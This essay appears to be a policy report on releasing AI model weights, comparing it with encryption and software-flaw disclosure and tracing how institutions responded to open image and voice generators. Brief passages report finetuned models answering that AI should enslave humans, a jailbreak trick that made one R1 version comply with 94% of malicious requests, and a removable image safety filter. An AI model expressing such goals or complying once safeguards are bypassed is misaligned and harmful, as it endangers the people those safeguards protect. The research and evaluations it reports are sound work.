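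Researchers who study further training need the weights less. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The main experiment used GPT-4o through OpenAI's hosted training service, and the trained model gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect was weaker in an open model with 32 billion parameters. But only OpenAI's staff could examine what had changed inside GPT-4o, so outside researchers who wanted to study the internal changes had to use open models.

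James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the institute that releasing a model's weights amounts to "open distribution", because outsiders still can't see the training data or the training code. They can't, for example, trace the model's cultural assumptions back to the data it was trained on.

### Do researchers use the largest open models?

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, listed faster safety research outside AI companies among the main benefits of open weights. A commenter objected that safety researchers had "barely used" the full versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The commenter wrote that they mostly worked with models of 8 or 32 billion parameters, which a company can release without releasing its best model. The reply was that people did use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and would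 increasingly move to somewhat bigger ones.

Both sides were giving impressions, but the experiments above fit the objection fairly well. The largest model in the refusal study had 72 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as R1, which isn't surprising given the cost of the hardware.

Governments are an exception because they sometimes need the weights to evaluate a model. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of three full-size DeepSeek models, which it had downloaded and run on its own servers. When evaluators used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Evaluators could have sent the same requests to DeepSeek's API, but that would have shown a Chinese company what they were testing, and they could not have been sure which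 model was answering.

Researchers can also study large models without owning the hardware. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project based at Northeastern University, has hosted Llama 3.1 405B so that researchers can read and alter its activations remotely. A company could offer the same access to a model whose weights it never publishes. Greenblatt accepts that better access for safety researchers would substantially reduce the benefits of open weights. But the company would choose the researchers and could end their access if it disliked the results.

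### Practical defence

For defenders, the best reason to want weights is often confidentiality. With the weights, a bank or hospital can search its own software for flaws without sending the code to anyone. It can also adapt the model to its systems and keep using it if the supplier withdraws the product. Researchers can also use open generators to build detectors of generated content.

If a developer starts by releasing the weights, attackers get the same benefits as defenders on the same day, without monitoring, so defenders get no head start. With a hosted model, the developer can give defenders one, such as the early access for infrastructure operators that OpenAI proposed. The developer can still publish the weights later, after one of the stages between hosted and open release.

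### Which channels need weights

The public can become familiar with AI, and politicians can start paying attention to it, without access to model weights. Hosted products have brought about most of this, and faster than open weights have. Defenders need the weights in particular cases, mainly where data must stay private or losing access would be dangerous, and the benefits in those cases have to justify giving attackers the weights too.

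Independent study is the strongest reason to release weights, at least until outsiders get deep access that developers can't revoke at will. But most of this research needs models that a university can afford to run, and it can often wait. The need for independent study is therefore a good reason to publish capable small models, and perhaps large ones after a delay, but a much weaker reason to publish each new frontier model as soon as it is ready.

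## How did societies adapt to earlier dual-use information technologies?

Supporters of open AI models often cite two older disputes over technology that helps both attackers and defenders. One was over strong encryption, which governments tried to keep from spreading, and the other was over whether to publish details of software security holes. In both cases, the public got access before institutions adapted, and adaptation took longer than people tend to remember.

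### Strong encryption

Encryption was almost entirely a military technology until 1977, when the US government adopted a cipher designed by IBM as its Data Encryption Standard (DES). A DES key is 56 bits long, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Critics said from the start that this was too few, and some suspected that the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to be able to try them all. The agency tried to slow academic work on encryption. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers could break export law, but the talk went ahead.

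The government had more success with export controls. It classed encryption products as munitions, so a company needed a licence for each foreign customer. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, argue that this weakened security inside the United States too. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and making a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive. A 1992 deal gave quick approval to products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing a key, so a 56-bit DES key took 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as much work to find as a 40-bit key. A personal computer of the time could find a 40-bit key in about a month.

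In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than US export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad, and a federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it. Hardly anybody wanted the government's own alternative, the Clipper programme of 1993, which offered an 80-bit cipher with a built-in way for officials to read messages.

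PGP made strong encryption available to anyone who looked for it, but most people didn't. About a decade later, Diffie and Landau still described the encrypted share of the world's communications as minuscule. Encryption protects a conversation only if both sides have it, and building it into ordinary products took money and cooperation that could not come from offering a free download.

### What the cracking of DES changed

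In 1977, the Stanford cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a Data Encryption Standard (DES) key in about a day. Nobody publicly found a key until 1997, when a large network of computers did it in about five months. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, did it in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. In January 1999, the same machine and volunteers' computers together found a key in nearly 23 hours, after searching a little over a quarter of the possible keys at 240 billion keys a second.

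NIST, the US standards agency, announced on 2 January 1997 that it would develop a successor to DES. Nobody had publicly cracked the cipher by then, so these demonstrations did not cause the government to replace it. NIST then ran an open contest in which cryptographers from many countries attacked each other's designs, and in 2001 it adopted a Belgian design as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). In the meantime, organisations could use Triple DES, which runs DES three times in a row with different keys. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* records this method as the recommended stopgap.

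The demonstration more plausibly influenced export policy. In September 1998, two months after EFF's result, the government announced it would relax its controls on 56-bit products. But the rules were already loosening. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* lists earlier concessions for banks and for products that kept a spare key for the authorities. The National Research Council had called for looser rules in 1996, and American companies had complained for years about losing customers to foreign competitors.

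Specialists learned little from the crack. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) told programmers that DES was already known to be insecure, but that officials could no longer plausibly recommend it. EFF accused officials of having pressed industry to use the cipher without revealing how easy it was to break, and a working machine made that charge hard to rebut. The demonstration probably moved institutions faster than two decades of warnings had, but support for the policy was already weakening.

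By January 2000 companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review. Schwartz (2000) reported in *U.S. Eases Encryption Export Rules* that law enforcement and security officials had warned that strong encryption would cripple their ability to track criminals and terrorists. The government accepted some of that risk but kept a licensing process for sales to foreign governments and armies. The old restrictions had also weakened security. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using weak keys left over from the export rules of the 1990s.

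### Publishing attack tools and software flaws

In April 1995 two security researchers, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, gave away a program called SATAN, which scanned a network for well-known security holes. Newspapers predicted a wave of break-ins. Farmer and Venema had announced the release in advance, and the CERT Coordination Center, a US-funded body that handles security incidents, published advice on closing the holes. A team at the US Department of Energy released a program that detected SATAN's scans. The predicted wave never came, but SATAN only found holes that administrators could already close, and it did not break in through them.

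Metasploit, which H. D. Moore first released in 2003, is a free collection of working attack programs that a user can aim at a chosen machine. Security teams use it to test their defences, and criminals use it too. It has let anyone with modest skills try attacks that once took an expert, so defenders have had to assume that such people will try them.

People also argued about whether to publish the flaws themselves. In the early 1990s many researchers, tired of software companies ignoring their private reports, began posting full details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, a practice called full disclosure. Companies complained that this helped attackers before users could protect themselves. The compromise, now called coordinated disclosure, was to tell the company first and set a deadline for publishing the flaw. In 2000 CERT decided to publish after 45 days whether or not a fix existed.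 Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, chose 90 days in 2014 and later added 30 more for users to install the fix if the company had released it by the deadline.

### Does disclosure speed up repairs or attacks?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT and the security site SecurityFocus to study how long companies took to fix flaws. At any given moment, a company that had not yet released a fix was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. This is good evidence for setting a deadline after which a flaw is published, because the threat of publication gives the company a reason to hurry.

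*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) measured how disclosing software flaws affects attacks, using 14 honeypots. Honeypots are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so almost anything that tries to get in is an attack. The study matched the traffic to 328 known flaws during nine periods of about a week each, from November 2002 to December 2003. Publishing a flaw that had no patch raised attacks on it by 0.74 per machine per day, compared with flaws that stayed secret. The increase was only 0.11 in a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws. Only 44 of the flaws attracted any attacks, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and decoys can't show attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

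Patches helped attackers too. The first attack came after 40 days on average when a flaw became public without a patch, but after only 16 days when a patch came out at the same time, probably because attackers could study the patch to see what it repaired.

Users therefore have to install a fix quickly, and they often don't. The delay between when a fix becomes visible and when users install it is called the patch gap. According to *Monthly Patch Release Schedules*, in 2004 it took 21 days to patch half of the vulnerable machines exposed to the internet, and 62 days to patch half of those inside company networks. If the same fraction of the remaining machines was patched each day, about 59% of the exposed machines would still have been vulnerable on day 16.

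Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, had found the same weakness in CERT's records for 1996 to 1999. They examined the three kinds of flaw with the most reported incidents, counting only confirmed intrusions. One flaw was in phf, a small program for looking up names and addresses through a web server. A researcher disclosed it in February 1996, and instructions for fixing it followed within weeks. Somebody published a script that automated the attack in June, but intrusions did not rise sharply until August. They continued until November 1998.

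In all three cases, a patch had been available for at least a month before the reported intrusions. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that automation, more than disclosure, set off the mass attacks, and that good maintenance would have prevented almost all of them. They acknowledged that scripts can only follow disclosure, so disclosure may have been an indirect cause. They chose the most heavily attacked flaws and relied on reports from victims who came forward, so the pattern may not hold for flaws in general.

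Publishing a working attack doesn't seem to make users hurry to patch the flaw. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study of 473 exploited flaws by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute. When attack code came out before the patch, criminals got a head start and companies showed no extra urgency to fix the flaw. Disclosure puts pressure on the company that writes the patch, because its reputation suffers, but much less on the thousands of organisations that have to install it.

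Damage from attacks seems to have changed more behaviour than disclosing flaws did. In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread through flaws that Microsoft had already patched. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features, and over the next few years the company introduced a monthly patch schedule and pushed users towards automatic updates. Much of this adaptation came after the harm that disclosure was supposed to prevent.

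In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla doubted that searching for software flaws was worthwhile. He examined whether it lets defenders find flaws before attackers do and whether it makes software better overall. Even with assumptions chosen to favour a positive answer, he found little evidence that software was running out of flaws. If the supply is practically endless, removing one flaw does little for security, while announcing it tells attackers about a flaw they can exploit.

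### When publishing helps the defence

OpenAI drew on this history when it held back GPT-2 and called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that OpenAI's critics drew on it too. Two Brown University students who replicated GPT-2 compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that was common before disclosing software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that both sides relied too much on the example of computer security, where publication is unusually helpful to defenders.

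Publication helps attackers most when they can apply the knowledge but could not have produced it themselves. It matters little to those who would have made the discovery anyway or who can't use it. A published scientific insight mostly helps experts, while published model weights help people who lack the money to train a model.

Defenders also gain from publication only if they didn't already have the knowledge. Beyond that, they need an effective fix and a way to spread it at reasonable cost. Software usually meets both conditions. A patch often takes weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users over the internet. Other weaknesses are harder to repair:

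| Weakness | Is there a fix? | How does it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually a patch | Over the internet, often automatically |
| The short DES key | A stronger cipher | Organisation by organisation, over years |
| A lock system whose master key can be worked out from an ordinary key | Only a different lock system | Building by building |
| Trust in a familiar voice | Partial, such as calling back on a known number | Through new habits and company rules |

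In the last example, from 2019, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody wants to give up. AI does things that normally take a human, so Shevlane and Dafoe expect its misuse to exploit social habits like this more often than the misuse of software bugs does. Detection may not solve the problem, because a system that catches fake voices might have to monitor everybody's calls.

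A rough calculation shows how much depends on the fix. Take harm as the rate of attacks multiplied by the time until there is a fix. If disclosure multiplies the attack rate by a and the waiting time by b, then

harm after disclosure = a × b × harm before

The finding that companies are about 2.5 times as likely to release a patch at any given moment after disclosure implies that b is about 0.4, if that likelihood stays constant over time. Disclosure then reduces harm as long as attacks rise less than 2.5-fold. Where no fix is possible, b is 1, and any increase in attacks means disclosure adds to harm. This calculation makes disclosure look better than it is because it leaves out the patch gap.

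Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They consider only the effects on security, so other benefits could still justify publication.

Their division between software and society is a little too neat. A bank can protect millions of customers by changing one rule about large payments, even though the weakness lies in people. AI that finds flaws in software also creates a problem in software, where patches work best. But their argument is convincing for weaknesses that each person has to manage alone, such as trusting a voice that sounds like a friend's.

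They also reject the popular defence of publication that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every laboratory reasoned this way, everything would be published, so they want researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to decide. That is a sensible question for a regulator or a professional body, but it is less useful to a single company with rivals in other countries, because its restraint may change very little.

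### The security overhang

The best argument from computer security for exposing society to AI appears in *Thoughts on open source AI*, a forum post that its author endorsed only about 50%. The post argues that if well-meaning hackers kept every flaw they found to themselves, unrepaired flaws would build up (a "security overhang") until somebody hostile found them. Society may have a similar backlog of weaknesses to AI, such as laboratories that make DNA to order without checking what the customer wants it for. That gap needs fixing whether or not anyone releases a model, because a later system could exploit it.

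The post suggests that AI developers should release a model's weights only once society can withstand the harms, rather than release them and let society catch up. It draws on how Google handled an attack on SHA-1, a widely used method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Google first published proof that the attack worked, without enough detail for others to repeat it easily, and gave everyone 90 days to stop using SHA-1. An AI developer would likewise test what new harms its model could cause, tell the people affected, and help them prepare before it published the weights.

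Unlike coordinated disclosure in software, the post's plan gives society no deadline. A developer whose model could help design a pathogen might have to wait ten years for a defence. Coordinated disclosure works because companies that delay face publication, and the plan removes that pressure. The post suggests that governments fine companies that delay instead. A commenter replied that nobody would have much reason to certify a model as safe, and that testers could never rule out every new harm, so the plan would amount to a ban on open models.

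That objection is strong, partly because later tools can make an already published model more dangerous. The post also expressed hope that much better hosted models would help defend against open ones, which it described as about two years behind. By late 2026, open models were only months behind. Still, the idea of a security overhang is sound even without the release plan, because defenders can also use a hosted model to look for these weaknesses.

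### What encryption and software had that AI may lack

People who disclosed a software flaw described one known weakness in one product, and they could hold back the dangerous details until a patch was ready. A model's weights contain all of its abilities, including some that nobody has found yet, so a developer can't publish the harmless ones and delay the rest.

In these earlier cases, an organization was also responsible for responding. NIST could choose a new cipher, and Microsoft could rewrite Windows. No one has comparable authority over how people judge a voice on the phone, or over downloaded copies of an open model.

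The remedies were also well understood. Cryptographers knew in 1977 that a longer key would be harder to guess, and programmers generally know how to fix a bug once they have seen it. But defending against some uses of AI, such as help with designing a pathogen, may require a vaccine that does not exist.

Finally, society had time to adapt, and most mistakes along the way were survivable. A company could rebuild its computers after the Code Red worm. NIST took almost five years to approve a replacement for the DES encryption standard and did not withdraw DES until 2005, seven years after EFF's machine had broken it in under three days. AI went from the full release of GPT-2 to the models of late 2026 in about the same seven years.

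## How did institutions respond to open image and voice generators?

AI-generated images and voices, which no software patch can guard against, were the first large test of the adaptation argument. By late 2026, platforms, schools, banks and lawmakers had all responded. But most of the new laws took about three to four years, and the most easily counted harm was still growing when they came into force.

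### Stable Diffusion and its safeguards

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in two steps. In August 2022 it gave the code to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Less than two weeks later, on 22 August, it published the weights for everyone, whereas OpenAI had spread the release of GPT-2 over nine months. The model ran on most recent consumer hardware, as Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) noted. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the crucial difference from DALL-E, OpenAI's hosted image generator, was that Stability had "released the whole thing".

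Stable Diffusion allowed pictures of public figures, which DALL-E 2 blocked. Stability's licence banned using the model to harm children, and the model's code included a filter for explicit pictures, but users could switch it off with a small change. In November 2022 Stability released a second version, trained on data from which it had removed most explicit images. According to TechInformed's *Internet set to become awash with AI-generated child abuse images*, researchers a year later saw people on the dark web complaining that the latest version made sexual content harder to produce. But nobody had to upgrade, and the older versions stayed in circulation.

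In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found that some of Stable Diffusion's training data was illegal. The model was trained on LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of captioned images. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported that the team had found 3,226 suspected items of child sexual abuse material through these links, and that outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of them. The introduction to *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview with the Stanford report's author, names Stable Diffusion 1.5 as one of the models trained on the data.

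LAION, the group behind the list, withdrew it at once and republished it in August 2024 with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). That month Runway, the company that had published version 1.5, also took its copy of the model off Hugging Face, but other people had copies and uploaded them again. A proper assessment between the two steps of the release might have caught the problem in the data, but nobody looked until it was too late to repair anything except the dataset.

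### Child abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, saw its first AI-generated examples in spring 2023. They were recognizable by misplaced body parts and mismatched backgrounds. By October, trained analysts could not tell the most convincing ones from photographs, according to the IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). Less convincing images did come first, as the adaptation argument requires, but they gave only about half a year's warning.

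In one month, users of a single dark web forum posted 20,254 AI-generated images. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) examined the 11,108 that looked most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 of them criminal under British law. The people who made the images could legally download all the software they needed and run it offline, where no company could detect what they were doing.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity, has acted on more reports of realistic AI-generated child sexual abuse material every year. It acted on 42 in 2023, according to its *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, and its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 193 for 2024 and 491 for 2025. The number of videos rose much faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. IWF thinks the open video generators that several developers published in 2025 may have contributed to the rise, but it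 adds that the counts also depend on where its analysts search and what the public reports.

IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open models as offenders' "tool of choice". Some forums ban members who try to use hosted tools such as Grok, fearing that the company running them could identify users. In December 2025, one dark web forum offered 202 specially adapted models, some of which imitated known abuse victims.

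### Schools

Schools encountered the problem mostly through nudify apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. In one Spanish case in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) says 11 boys had made or shared the images. In 2024, South Koreans found networks on the messaging app Telegram circulating thousands of sexual deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) of victims from more than 200 schools, universities and military units. Over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers.

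The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, found that about 15% of high school students it surveyed about the 2023–24 school year knew of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school. Many schools did not know how to respond. A private school in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, received an anonymous tip about sexual deepfakes in November 2023 but did not tell the police, and the images kept spreading into the following year. Prosecutors charged two boys over images of about 60 girls, and the head of the school left after parents threatened to sue.

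South Korea's government responded within weeks by making it a crime even to possess or view sexual deepfakes, but these had been spreading since late 2017, when a Reddit user began posting face-swapped pornography. Free software for making them followed in January 2018, so the problem was foreseeable more than five years before most schools had to deal with it.

### Platforms and model hosts

Reddit banned sexual deepfakes in February 2018, and most large platforms did the same. Enforcing these bans was harder. In January 2024 one post on X with fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift got more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before X removed it. X then blocked searches for Swift's name for a few days. The pictures had reportedly come from a hosted Microsoft tool, and Microsoft tightened its filters within days.

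Search engines and payment companies often did more to limit fake sexual images than the sites that hosted them. Google changed its rankings in 2024 and reported that people searching for such images of a named person saw over 70% fewer of them. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes closed in May 2025 after a company it depended on withdrew its service. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024, and several of the sites later went offline.

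Sites that host open models faced a different problem, because the harmful item was a file that people used somewhere else. Civitai, which opened in late 2022, let users share adapted versions of Stable Diffusion and similar models. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models built to imitate identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women.

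Civitai banned AI models made to depict real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Users saved thousands of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. By then, most of these models' 15 million downloads had happened.

### Voice cloning and the Biden robocall

In 2019 a student in Belgium published free code that could imitate a voice from a few seconds of speech, but the results were rough. Good clones became easy to make in January 2023, when the start-up ElevenLabs opened a hosted service. Within days, users of the forum 4chan were faking recordings of celebrities reading out abuse, and ElevenLabs restricted cloning to paying customers, who are easier to trace.

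Open voice models soon caught up. In late 2023 the German company Coqui published the weights of a model that could copy a voice from about six seconds of speech. People can still download the model, but Coqui closed in early 2024 and can no longer respond to complaints about it. Hosted services could control how their models were used, but often didn't. In March 2025 the American magazine Consumer Reports tested six of them and found that four asked for little more than the user's word that the speaker had agreed to have their voice copied.

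On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a voice like President Biden's told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording, apparently with software from ElevenLabs. The company suspended the account within the week. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers therefore need the recipient's consent to use one.

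The FCC could act within 18 days because it only had to interpret a law it already enforced. But the ruling changed less than it might seem. The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller ID, which would have been illegal with a human voice too. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. The ruling gives the authorities and recipients of unwanted calls another way to act against callers they can identify, but it was already illegal to defraud a grandmother by calling her in her grandson's voice.

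### Banks and call centres

Some banks let customers identify themselves by voice. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain with an ElevenLabs clone of his voice. In November 2024 a BBC reporter did the same at two other British banks, Santander and Halifax.

In March 2024 OpenAI described its own voice-cloning tool, which needed 15 seconds of speech, but did not release it to the public. It urged banks to phase out voice authentication and said it wanted to start a discussion about how society could adapt. In July 2025 Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity, and that this terrified him. Those institutions could have changed the rule themselves, and by then there had been a public cloning product, several embarrassing demonstrations and OpenAI's explicit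 warning.

Microsoft shut down its cloud service for recognising speakers in September 2025, and Amazon ended a similar service for call centres in May 2026, so businesses that relied on these services had to identify callers some other way. Either fear of voice cloning or weak sales would explain both decisions.

The changes that seem most likely to last work even when people can't recognise a fake. In 2024 the British bank Starling urged families to agree on a secret phrase for emergencies, and the FBI later gave similar advice. Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay most customers who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. Regulators designed that rule for ordinary fraud, but it protects victims of voice cloning just as well. It also gives banks a financial reason to question unusual payments.

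### What the new laws require

**United States.** The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on 19 May 2025. Its criminal ban on knowingly publishing real or synthetic intimate images without consent took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to prepare, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with known identical copies (FTC, 2026). The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, enforces this duty and sent warning letters to a dozen websites as enforcement began. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation. The Act covers publishing and hosting, so it does not stop anyone from making such an image on their own computer and keeping it there.

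In Britain, sharing a faked intimate image of an adult without consent has been a crime since January 2024. Creating one, or asking someone else to, became a crime in February 2026. AI-generated abuse images of children were already illegal under a 1994 amendment covering "pseudo-photographs", but the law did not cover the tools used to make them. In February 2025 the government proposed a new offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to produce such images. IWF recorded that Parliament was still debating it in March 2026. By October it was law, with penalties of up to five years in prison, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The offence covers models designed for abuse, so an ordinary open image generator remains legal.

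The British government has also moved to let approved bodies test whether AI models can produce abuse images. Until then, developers who tested this risked committing a crime, because a successful test would create an illegal image. The IWF points out that companies still have no legal duty to run such tests before releasing a model.

Since 1 September 2025, companies that offer AI generators in China have had to put a visible or audible label on content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's data. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about content that looks synthetic, even if it has no label. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads enforcement. These requirements extended rules in force since January 2023, which required labels on convincing fakes and consent from anyone whose face or voice a user edits.

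Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI generators to put a machine-readable mark on their output, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. The EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems in July, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), but Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that a voluntary code sets out how to do the marking. Anyone who runs an open model at home can leave the mark off or remove it.

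A Danish bill would give everyone a right over realistic imitations of themselves. Publishing one would require the person's consent until 50 years after their death, with exceptions for satire and parody, and platforms would have to treat violations like other illegal content. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) expected the law to take effect in July 2026, but IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advisory service for businesses, still called it a proposal on 1 June. The title of Wolters Kluwer's *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands* describes the approach as the right idea in the wrong legal framework. The bill uses copyright law, which normally protects works people create rather than their faces. A narrower likeness law in Tennessee, in force since July 2024, protects people's voices and allows lawsuits against anyone who distributes a tool made mainly for unauthorised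 imitation.

### How long the laws took

The table counts time from the release of Stable Diffusion's weights for images, and from the launch of ElevenLabs for cloned voices in automated calls. The harm column gives an early, well-documented case of the problem, which may come from another country. For China, the case is an April 2023 fraud in which a businessman sent 4.3 million yuan to someone who had used AI to pose as a friend on a video call. For the EU and Denmark, it is a faked recording of a party leader that circulated two days before Slovakia's September 2023 election.

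| Measure | First wide access | Documented harm | In force | Months since access | Months since harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ruling on cloned voices in automated calls | Jan 2023 | Jan 2024 | Feb 2024 | 13 | 1 |
| UK offence of sharing faked intimate images | Aug 2022 | Sept 2023 | Jan 2024 | 17 | 4 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act: ban on publishing | Aug 2022 | Sept 2023 | May 2025 | 33 | 20 |
| China's labelling rules of 2025 | Aug 2022 | Apr 2023 | Sept 2025 | 37 | 29 |
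| UK offence of creating faked intimate images | Aug 2022 | Sept 2023 | Feb 2026 | 42 | 29 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act: removal within 48 hours | Aug 2022 | Sept 2023 | May 2026 | 45 | 32 |
| EU labelling rules (Article 50) | Aug 2022 | Sept 2023 | Aug 2026 | 48 | 35 |
| UK ban on abuse-image generators | Aug 2022 | Spring 2023 | Between Mar and Oct 2026 | 43–50 | About 35–42 |
| Danish likeness law | Aug 2022 | Sept 2023 | Still a proposal in June 2026 | Over 46 | Over 33 |

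The median is three and a half years from first access. Counting from the face-swapping software of January 2018 would add four and a half years to the figures for intimate images.

The two fastest measures built on earlier legal work. The FCC used a 1991 law, and the British offence of sharing faked images grew out of a legal review that reported in July 2022, a month before Stable Diffusion came out. Lawmakers who began after the harm appeared usually needed two to three years, during which open generators went from flawed still pictures to realistic video with sound.

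### Which responses needed open weights?

Some responses clearly followed from open release. Britain banned abuse-image generators because offenders were adapting and trading downloaded models. LAION cleaned its dataset because outsiders could inspect it, which they could not have done if Stability had kept its training data secret. Civitai's rules dealt with a problem that arises only when people can modify a model and share the result.

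Hosted tools prompted many of the other responses. The FCC ruled after a call apparently made with ElevenLabs, and the same service exposed the weakness of voice authentication. In June 2025 the British Parliament passed a law against creating faked intimate images, but ministers brought it into force only after the Grok scandal of January 2026. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make such images also followed the scandal. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota ban on nudification tools. Masnick (2026) condemns such apps but thinks that the Minnesota law is far too broad and probably unconstitutional, and that social disapproval of them is still catching up with the technology.

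It is harder to tell whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act was a response to open models or to hosted products. Its best-known supporter was Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had used an app to make fake nudes of her in 2023. Apps like this usually run on the operator's own servers, so users experience them as hosted products, but many are built on openly released models, which made them cheap to set up.

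Other rules had little to do with either kind of release. The European Commission proposed labels for deepfakes in April 2021, and China published a draft of its first rules in January 2022, both before Stable Diffusion came out. Officials could already tell from face-swapping software and research roughly what was coming.

Open release therefore doesn't seem to have been necessary for most of the adaptation. The public could already try hosted image generators in the summer of 2022, and officials acted faster after a single scandal tied to a named company than they had during three years of warnings about downloaded models. Open weights mainly led to laws and rules against their own misuse. Supporters of open release can fairly reply that somebody would have published a good image generator sooner or later, and that a cruder model in 2022 was a better introduction than a realistic one in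 2025 would have been. But institutions didn't use the intervening years well, which weakens that argument.

### Did the harm fall?

The figures for AI-generated child abuse images don't suggest that releasing models openly, step by step, helped society adapt. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 2.8 times the 2025 total.

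The number of AI-generated still images the charity assessed fell by roughly a third in 2025, while videos rose from 13 to 3,443. It assessed 15,036 images and videos over 2024 and 2025, of which 8,029 were from 2025. That leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them stills. Analysts had the impression that offenders were switching to video, so a drop in one type of image can simply mean that people have found a more powerful tool. Of the new videos, 65% were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

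Children's own reports depend less on where analysts look. Report Remove, a British service for under-18s who want sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, about twice the rate of 2025, when it received 397 in the whole year, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. By the end of June, analysts had confirmed abuse material in 268 reports involving suspected fakes, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. Some of these fakes may not have involved AI, and some of the rise may mean that more children have heard of the service.

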